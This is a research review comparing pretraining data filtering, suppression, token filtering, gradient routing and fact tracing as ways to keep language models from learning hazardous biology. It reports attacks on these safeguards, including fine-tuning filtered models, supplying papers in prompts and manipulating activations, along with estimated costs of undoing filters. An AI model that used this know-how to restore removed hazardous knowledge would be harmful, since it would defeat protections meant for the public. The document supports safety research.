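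The "strong filter" skips the classifier and deletes everything the list flags. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of those in the final stage. The "weak filter" works the same way in pretraining but uses the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers replaced or repeated text to make up for the deletions, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Even running both the list and the classifier on all the data used 0.83% as much compute as training a model.

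The keyword list alone deletes far more than it needs to. When the researchers filtered the pretraining data with both stages and deleted only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be on the topic, they removed 0.94% of the data.

How much the list misses is harder to tell. It caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test, but those documents were scientific papers, rewritten versions of papers, and web pages that the list had already flagged, so the test couldn't reveal any relevant web pages it had missed. How much the trained models know about the topic is better evidence.

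### What the filtered models know

The main test was WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP benchmark. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions in six categories, including dual-use virology and viral vector research. Experts wrote the questions to test proxy knowledge, which is harmless but close to hazardous knowledge.

Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three large models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the options without the question.

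O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions. For one, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. For the other, they left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answers, as Oji and colleagues did. This version has 1,076 questions, because they dropped those that make no sense without the options.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
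|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP-Bio, 405 easily guessed questions | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| WMDP-Bio, other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
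| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

When the answer options were hidden, the strong filter lowered the model's performance to the level of random guessing. On the 868 harder multiple-choice questions, each filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing.

Some of what remained was probably skill at guessing rather than knowledge. The paper's figures imply that the three models given only the answer options got 27% to 34% of those 868 questions right, so the filtered models' scores of 34% and 35% are close to what a model can get by guessing well without the question.

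The filtered models might also have done worse because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those the keyword list flagged. Both gained about two points on the harder questions, so the gap between them stayed the same.

Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The largest drop was 1.7 points, on MMLU with the strong filter. The weakly filtered model's gain on LAMBADA may not be meaningful, because the paper gives the unfiltered model's score as 47.1% in one place and 51.9% in another.

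Filtering worked better here than the toy model of redundancy would predict for a common fact, which a model could still learn from the few documents a filter missed. This is probably partly because specialised biology appears in far fewer documents than Monet's birthplace does. The model may also forget what it learns from the occasional document that gets through, as the learnability threshold proposed by Chang, Park and colleagues would imply.

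### Training the models on the topic again

Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and train it further. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether this would restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 24,453 papers about the topic. The training went through the papers twice, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the WMDP questions were based on papers from this set.

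The baseline was circuit breaking, one of the strongest existing post-training defences. It trains adapters that redirect the model's internal activations on text about the topic and leave its activations on other text unchanged. A second version also trains the model against deliberate disturbances to those activations.

Before any further training, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden. After a little further training, the models with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level, while the filtered models improved but were still noticeably worse at the end of training. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering increased resistance to further training by more than a factor of ten.

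Training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which wasn't about the topic, quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. As in Deeb and Roger's tests, this suggests that the knowledge was still in the circuit-broken models' parameters, whereas the filtered models seem to have had much less of it to recover.

This resistance has limits. In its blog post on the experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI expects a filtered model to learn the topic if someone trains it on enough good data. O'Brien and colleagues argue that getting this data would be the main obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. But that figure includes the cost of writing exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

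Filtering may also work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It resisted retraining only slightly better than an unfiltered model, and it was much easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suggest that detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, while a model can adopt a toxic style without knowing anything specific.

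Teaching the models false information didn't help either. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with errors and added the rewritten versions to the final stage of training. This slightly slowed relearning on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models better at guessing.

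### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

A filter controls what a model learns in training, but not what someone later gives it to read. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of papers on the topic and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each one. A non-expert would find each question difficult without the abstract and trivial with it.

The filtered models scored close to random guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with them. They had learned enough general English and biology to use a passage on a topic largely missing from their training.

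This matters more for models that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could also find whatever a model finds by searching, so the model may add little. That argument is fair for looking up a single fact, but less convincing for a model that can find dozens of papers, explain them and combine their results.

Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, so it complements filtering. The combination was also more robust than either method alone when prompts contained example answers or when the researchers manipulated the models' activations. But no model resisted an attacker who first trained it on the topic and then supplied the abstracts.

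The weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its model's parameters private. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database on the sensitive topic only for approved researchers.

### Model size and durability in protein models

All of the *Deep Ignorance* models are the same size, so they don't show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues studied this question in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), using models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns to fill in hidden ones, much as a text model fills in missing words. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein.

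Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For non-viral proteins, the improvement was almost the same either way.

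As the models grew, the filtered ones improved more slowly on viral proteins than the unfiltered ones, so the gap between them widened.

Broader filters had a larger effect, but with diminishing returns. For the 650-million-parameter model, the narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the data and raised the prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.102, while the broadest removed 4.8% and raised it by 0.161. The broadest filter therefore removed 42 times as many entries for an increase in loss only 1.6 times as large.

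The damage also varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77% of the increase in loss that the researchers could assign to a family. For some other families, accuracy at predicting the effects of mutations hardly changed. A filter could therefore look effective on average even if it had little effect on the model's performance on the proteins of most concern.

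Further training on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. Larger models needed more compute, but even the largest needed only 14 to 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ calculations), or about $47 to $79 of processor time. By the usual estimate, pretraining that model took more than 5,000 exaFLOPs.

Training the largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original performance gap on viral proteins. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so a gap remained. Training on Wikipedia had no such effect on the *Deep Ignorance* models, but Wikipedia was also much less closely related to the test. Fine-tuning a filtered model for legitimate biology might therefore restore part of what the filter suppressed.

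Maiwald and colleagues also estimate, from the processor time used in *Deep Ignorance*, that undoing its filter would cost less than $100. That may be too low, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had not fully caught up by the end of training. The larger difference between the two cases is probably the data, since viral protein sequences are mostly public and already organised, while good text on a hazardous topic could be harder to collect.

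The comparisons between sizes are somewhat uncertain because each model was trained only once and all the models shared a single design. The models also trained for fewer steps than the originals they imitate. The effect of filtering was still growing when training stopped, so longer training might have made it larger.

### Adding suppression to filtering

A filtered model may still learn about the topic from the documents that remain. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to prevent this by using some of the removed documents to train the model against the topic. They used medicine as the topic and trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages:

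1. A classifier ranked the documents by medical content, and the researchers removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens.
2. They pretrained the model on the rest.
3. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most clearly medical of the removed documents.

The ordinary training steps between the gradient ascent steps probably repaired most of the general damage that gradient ascent often does. The largest model's loss on other web text was only 0.01 higher than without filtering.

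Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance by training each model on papers from PubMed, a medical database, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how many million tokens this took. RMU is the unlearning method described earlier, applied here to the filtered model.

| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
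| Filtering alone | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering with suppression (DETER) | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning took 20 times as many tokens with suppression as with filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, but the researchers used a weaker setting for the largest model, so the comparison across sizes isn't perfectly controlled.

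2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of what the model trained on. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had not fully recovered after 305 million tokens. Most of this difference may come from what each experiment measured. A model can get better at predicting PubMed papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning many medical facts.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested medical questions, which come closer to testing knowledge. DETER outperformed document filtering throughout a longer attack of about 16 million tokens, but by the end it was no better than a method that filters individual tokens.

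The main argument for filtering is that the model never learns the material, and this argument is weaker for suppression. DETER still trains its models on medical documents, though only to make them worse at predicting that text. Coalson and colleagues' models, also trained against selected text, kept the toxic behaviour in a form that could be switched back on. DETER's greater resistance to retraining suggests that it does more than hide the knowledge, but an attack on the model's activations might still recover some of it.

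### What the stand-ins leave unknown

None of these experiments directly measured how well a filter removes the ability to cause harm. *Deep Ignorance* used the proxy questions in WMDP-Bio, DETER used ordinary medicine, and the protein study measured predictions about viruses in general. Stand-ins like these let researchers publish their methods without publishing anything dangerous.

Text that is actually dangerous may be harder to find than the text O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. They built their keyword list from thousands of papers that experts had already labelled. A developer may have few labelled examples of dangerous text, and it may look much like ordinary science. On the other hand, there may be far less of it to remove.

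It is also unclear how exam scores relate to practical help. Causing serious harm with biology would take planning, laboratory skill and problem-solving, but WMDP-Bio tests only factual knowledge. A model could fail many of the questions and still help with the steps that matter most, or answer most of them correctly but lack one essential detail. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet links their measurements to biological risk.

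It is also unclear how much filtering harms a model's knowledge of legitimate science. O'Brien and colleagues checked high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the filtered topic. Filtering should damage useful knowledge most in those fields. DETER had a similar overlap between medicine and biology, and its largest model's loss rose by 0.59 on biology questions, compared with 0.16 on general ones.

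Finally, the models were small and the text was mostly English. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model answered only about half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and the researchers didn't train it to follow instructions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that a filter leaves in place, or learn them from text in other languages.

### What AI developers report

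According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), most leading AI companies use some basic data filtering for safety, but few of them say what they remove or measure the effect of removing it.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained a model from scratch. It scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered data. The difference is a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over random guessing. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly. The researchers left for later work the question of whether further training could restore the removed knowledge.

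They also found that a classifier's test score can be a poor predictor of how well it filters. Their best classifier scored 0.96 out of 1 on documents written by a language model, and a smaller one scored 0.94. But filtering real pretraining data with both in sequence slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions, while filtering with the smaller one alone lowered it. The model-written documents were probably too unlike real web pages.

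More recently, Anthropic and AE Studio have explored an alternative to filtering called GRAM. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants versions with and without some knowledge has to train two models. GRAM adds a separate group of neurons for each sensitive subject and lets only that group learn from text on the subject. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting the group removed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, measured by how well the models predicted text. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any of its released models.

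Anthropic's recent releases seem to rely mainly on controlling access. The *Claude Fable 5* system card describes two versions of one model with the same parameters. The generally available version has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted partners can use the other. Because the parameters are the same, filtering can't explain any difference between the versions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement. The Fable 5 card mentions filtering the training data, but its description of the filtering doesn't name any hazardous topics.

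OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material among the content the company filtered, but adds that filtering alone can't deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI reused those filters for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets.

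To see what an attacker could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI trained the larger model, with about 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology, using web browsing and data from human experts. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that even this version didn't reach OpenAI's "High" level of biological and chemical risk. The test was closer to real misuse than WMDP is, and the model was much larger than those in the public experiments. But without an unfiltered version for comparison, the result doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

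OpenAI has said less about its latest models. The training data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering only in general terms and as a way to reduce personal information. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for European regulators, describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". OpenAI may still be using its earlier filters, but neither description confirms this.

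Other developers' safety filters often don't target hazardous topics. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found mostly methods for filtering toxic or low-quality text, with little detail in the newer reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and defers filtering for specific harms until future models.

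Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" because of competition and concern about copyright (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Those reasons apply more to the training data than to the results of filtering. A company could publish the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model, as Anthropic did in 2025, without revealing which documents it removed.

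## Tracing single hazardous facts compared with filtering the topic

The strong filter that O'Brien and colleagues used deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents to keep a model from learning one area of biology. A developer concerned about only a few hundred dangerous facts might try to delete just the documents traced to those facts and keep the rest of the science. No published experiment seems to compare the two approaches directly. Indirect evidence favours the topic filter when the danger is serious, mainly because the documents a tracer misses may be enough to teach the model the fact.

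In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test. They fine-tuned O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from papers on the removed topic. They then scored each token with MAGIC, which works backwards through a whole training run to calculate how each piece of data affected the result. Retraining without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised the loss on the harder WMDP-Bio questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

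Attribution clearly found tokens that mattered more than average, but a rise of 0.062 in loss would lower the probability of a right answer only from 50% to about 47%. The trace covered the whole exam instead of single facts, and it was not compared with a topic filter, which would have deleted most of this training text.

### What tracing could save

Most documents that a topic filter deletes are harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that, in a test, only 44% of the documents flagged by O'Brien and colleagues' filter were relevant. The share may be much lower in the real corpus, because adding a classifier to the keyword list cut the deletions to about a ninth.

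Tracing could also find sources outside the expected topic. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, learned some French from phrases quoted in those pages. A filter that removed French documents would have kept them. A step in making a toxin might appear in a court report that a biology filter would also keep.

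Some evidence suggests that narrow deletions can have narrow effects. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viral proteins, their 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families. However, they could look up which virus each protein came from in a public database, and nobody has a comparably complete index of the documents that state a given fact.

### Filtering words instead of documents

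A topic filter can spare more legitimate science by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to remove medicine but keep the neighbouring subject of biology. They used a larger model's internal features to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier to flag such tokens throughout the corpus. They either kept the flagged tokens in the input without training the model to predict them, or replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

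The placeholder version worked better. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would if trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. In a separate comparison of 521-million-parameter models, token filtering also reduced performance on biology less for the same drop in performance on medicine.

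These ratios make the practical difference look larger than it is, because each further improvement in a model's loss takes much more compute than the last. On two medical exams, both kinds of filtering reduced the largest models' scores to near what guessing would give. The difference was clearer in written answers, where token filtering reduced correctness more than document filtering did.

Glarou and Jaggi tested token filtering independently and found a smaller advantage. At about a billion parameters, it took 2.2 times as much further training on medical papers to undo as document filtering did. It also did more damage to biology:

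| Filter | Increase in loss, medical questions | Increase in loss, biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Both filters damaged medicine about three times as much as biology. Token filtering removed more, but in this test it wasn't clearly more selective. Glarou and Jaggi didn't adjust the two filters to do equal damage to medicine, so their result doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's.

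Token filtering removes a whole topic, so nobody has to list individual facts. Rathi and Radford suggest that future work choose tokens by their influence, because their classifier finds words about medicine, which may not be the words from which a model learns medicine.

### Missed copies and needless deletions

To compare the two kinds of error, suppose that 100,000 documents in a corpus of 100 million state a target fact. Suppose also that the topic filter deletes the same share of the corpus as O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter did. Coverage is the share of the fact's documents that a method removes, and precision is the share of the removed documents that state the fact.

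| | Topic filter | Tracer |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | 8,420,000 | 120,000 |
| Removed documents that state the fact | 98,000 | 80,000 |
| Other documents lost | 8,322,000 | 40,000 |
| Documents stating the fact that remain | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Coverage | 98% | 80% |
| Precision | 1.2% | 67% |

The tracer removes about 1/200 as many other documents as the topic filter but leaves ten times as many copies of the fact. Which error matters more depends on how easily the model learns the fact. The next table uses the earlier toy model of redundancy, in which each remaining document has an independent chance of teaching the fact.

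| Chance of learning from one document | No removal | After topic filter | After tracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 18% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 2% | 18% |

Both methods fail if the fact is easy to learn, and the topic filter needlessly removes 8.3 million other documents. If the fact is hard to learn, the filter can succeed where the tracer fails. The tracer's high precision means that it removes few harmless documents, but the model can still learn the fact from the copies the tracer misses.

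A hazardous fact is probably much rarer than this. If only 100 documents state it and coverage stays the same, the filter leaves two copies and the tracer leaves 20. If each remaining copy has a 1-in-10 chance of teaching the model the fact, the model learns it 19% of the time after filtering and 88% after tracing.

A tracer could improve its coverage by removing more documents. If it had to delete a million documents to find 98,000 of the 100,000 copies, it would still keep about nine-tenths of the other documents that the topic filter removes. The fairest comparison is therefore how many other documents each method removes at the same coverage. But even 80% coverage is optimistic for a gradient-based tracer. In Yu and colleagues' benchmark, the standard versions found at most about half of the relevant documents when there were 50 per fact.

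The example also covers only one fact. If each additional trace removed another 40,000 different harmless documents, tracing about 208 facts would remove as many as the topic filter. The traces would overlap, though, because many papers would support several facts. Some of the documents counted as harmless in the first table may also state other dangerous facts, which the topic filter removes without anyone having to know about them.

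### The problem of listing the facts

Tracing can only target facts that somebody has listed. An expert might list the ingredients of a weapon but overlook the storage temperature that makes it work. A topic filter would probably remove both.

The list is also sensitive because tracing requires the questions and their correct answers, so a complete list would be close to a set of instructions. The results could be almost as dangerous, because they rank the documents most useful for learning each fact. Matlin and colleagues warn that maps from abilities to their sources could help someone poison training data or concentrate harmful skills in a model. A topic filter also needs examples, but O'Brien and colleagues could build theirs largely from published papers.

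Gradient-based tracing also works best on a model that has already learned the facts, so the developer may have to train a dangerous model first to find which documents to remove when training a safer one. Keyword search doesn't require such a model, but it can miss documents that express the fact in other words.

TrackStar needs most of its compute before the first question, because it can store compressed gradients for the whole corpus and reuse them. MAGIC requires another pass back through the training run for each question. When Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and compared predicted effects with those in 400 retrained models, the average rank correlation was 0.98 for MAGIC and 0.18 for TrackStar. TrackStar is the easiest to use on hundreds of facts, but it was the least accurate of the four methods they tested.

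### Facts that no document states

Even perfectly tracing every statement of a fact might not be enough to remove it from a model. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes experiments in which models worked out facts that appeared in none of their training documents. In one, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between real cities and places with invented names, such as "City 50337". Each of these places had about 5,000 examples, all giving its distance from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away.

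The training documents gave distances between City 50337 and other cities, but none said that City 50337 was Paris. After training, the model could often name the city and its country and say what people eat there, without having the distances in its prompt or a chance to write out its reasoning. In other tasks, models inferred the bias of a coin from individual flips and the definition of a function from examples of its output.

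No training document here states that City 50337 is Paris, so there is no such document to delete. A tracer might find some of the distances, but each reveals very little by itself, and a model could probably infer the city's identity without any one of them. A topic filter for Paris would also miss the documents containing these distances, since they mention neither Paris nor France.

The experiment made the model's task easier by supplying thousands of consistent clues in a short round of fine-tuning and only requiring it to connect a new name to a city it already knew. Even so, the results were unreliable, and the researchers leave open how much this matters in practice. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them, so stronger models may need fewer clues.

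A model can infer removed facts from the text that remains under both approaches, but this is probably a bigger problem for tracing, which deliberately keeps the surrounding science. A topic filter removes many of the clues along with the statements, but it can't remove all of them, because some are ordinary biology. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that a model might learn enough from general biology even if a developer filtered out everything specific to weapons.

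### Confining a topic to removable parameters

GRAM, the method from the previous section that keeps each sensitive subject in removable neurons, builds on Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing. In gradient routing, labelled text on a sensitive subject mainly updates a chosen group of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training.

Once some parameters specialise in a topic, they also help the model predict unlabelled text on it, so the rest of the network has less to learn from that text. This effect, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption, is the main attraction of the approach. It could partly compensate for missed copies, which are the main weakness of tracing.

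To test the idea on hazardous knowledge, they trained a 700-million-parameter model and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "influenza". Deleting the chosen parameters also severely damaged the model's performance on ordinary text, but a short round of further training mostly repaired it. After they then retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was 0.182 higher than before on virology papers and 0.032 higher on ordinary text. The increase on virology papers was nearly the same (0.171) when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the effect had spread to other words.

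Shilov and colleagues refined the method and measured how much the rest of the model still learned from unlabelled text. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish parameters, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on just under a million Spanish tokens. Larger models leaked less, though the largest had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also much easier to separate from English than one biological fact is from another.

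A more realistic test used English Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. The method gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than deleting the biology articles did. It needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for a broad topic filter and seven times as much as for RMU.

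Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, compared GRAM with filtering when half the training data had no labels. After removal, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. GRAM worked better than filtering when labels were missing, but the model still kept much of its ability on those subjects.

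These experiments removed broad subjects, and absorption could be a drawback when removing a single fact. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal representation, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Parameters set aside for Monet's birthplace might also absorb the birthplaces of other painters. Roland and colleagues mention concurrent work by Ghosal and others that isolates many individual facts, but at only one model size.

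Other methods isolate text by its source. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports removing memorised passages this way without harming general performance, and *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) assigns removable parts of the model to each source. This suits a publisher that wants its articles removed, but a fact in thousands of sources would remain in the model unless the developer switched off the parts tied to all of them.

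### Using traces to check a topic filter

Tracing may be more useful for finding a filter's mistakes than for replacing the filter. A developer could filter first, then trace only the hazardous facts that a model trained on the filtered data can still state. If several traces led to Persian pages or to tables in patent applications, the developer could extend the filter to cover all such text.

This doesn't require a complete trace, because one missed document can reveal a whole category of them. It also fits Matlin and colleagues' argument that attribution should produce rules that developers can test and reuse on new data. It would work less well if the missed documents had nothing in common, or if the model had inferred the fact from scattered clues.

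The reverse approach, using traces to decide which deleted documents to restore, is riskier. A document that states the fact can have a low influence score because other documents state it too, so restoring thousands of low-scoring documents could bring the fact back. A classifier that reads each document, like the second stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter, is a better way to reduce needless deletions.

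### An experiment that would decide the matter

A direct comparison could use medicine as the topic and invented medical facts as the targets, so that the researchers would know where every copy was:

1. Add 400 invented facts to a pretraining corpus, some in 10 documents and others in 100 or 1,000. State them in plain sentences, paraphrases, translations and tables. Put some copies in documents that aren't about medicine, and leave some facts to be inferred from several documents.
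2. Give the tracing team a list of only half the facts.
3. Train models from scratch after deleting documents chosen by a topic filter, by BM25, by a gradient-based tracer, and by a language model that reads the documents with the list in hand. Include a token-level topic filter and a topic filter checked with traces.
4. For comparison, train models on all the data, on data with random deletions, and on data with every document that states or implies the invented facts removed.
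5. Repeat each deletion at several sizes and with several random seeds, so that the methods can be compared at equal damage to biology and other medical knowledge.
6. Test the listed and unlisted facts in several formats and languages. Then train each model on some of the facts and test it on the others, as Deeb and Roger did.

The comparison should count all the compute, including what is used to train any model needed only for tracing. Matlin and colleagues recommend giving the rival methods the same total budget. A university laboratory should be able to afford the experiment at a modest scale, since Glarou and Jaggi trained their billion-parameter models on five A100 processors.

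Tracing would be the better choice if the models it produced had no more knowledge of the listed facts than models never trained on those facts, and kept more knowledge of biology than the topic-filtered models. If they still had knowledge of the unlisted hazardous facts, tracing would be suitable only when a short list covers all the hazardous facts. If the language model given the list found the documents as well as tracing did, there would be little reason to compute gradients.
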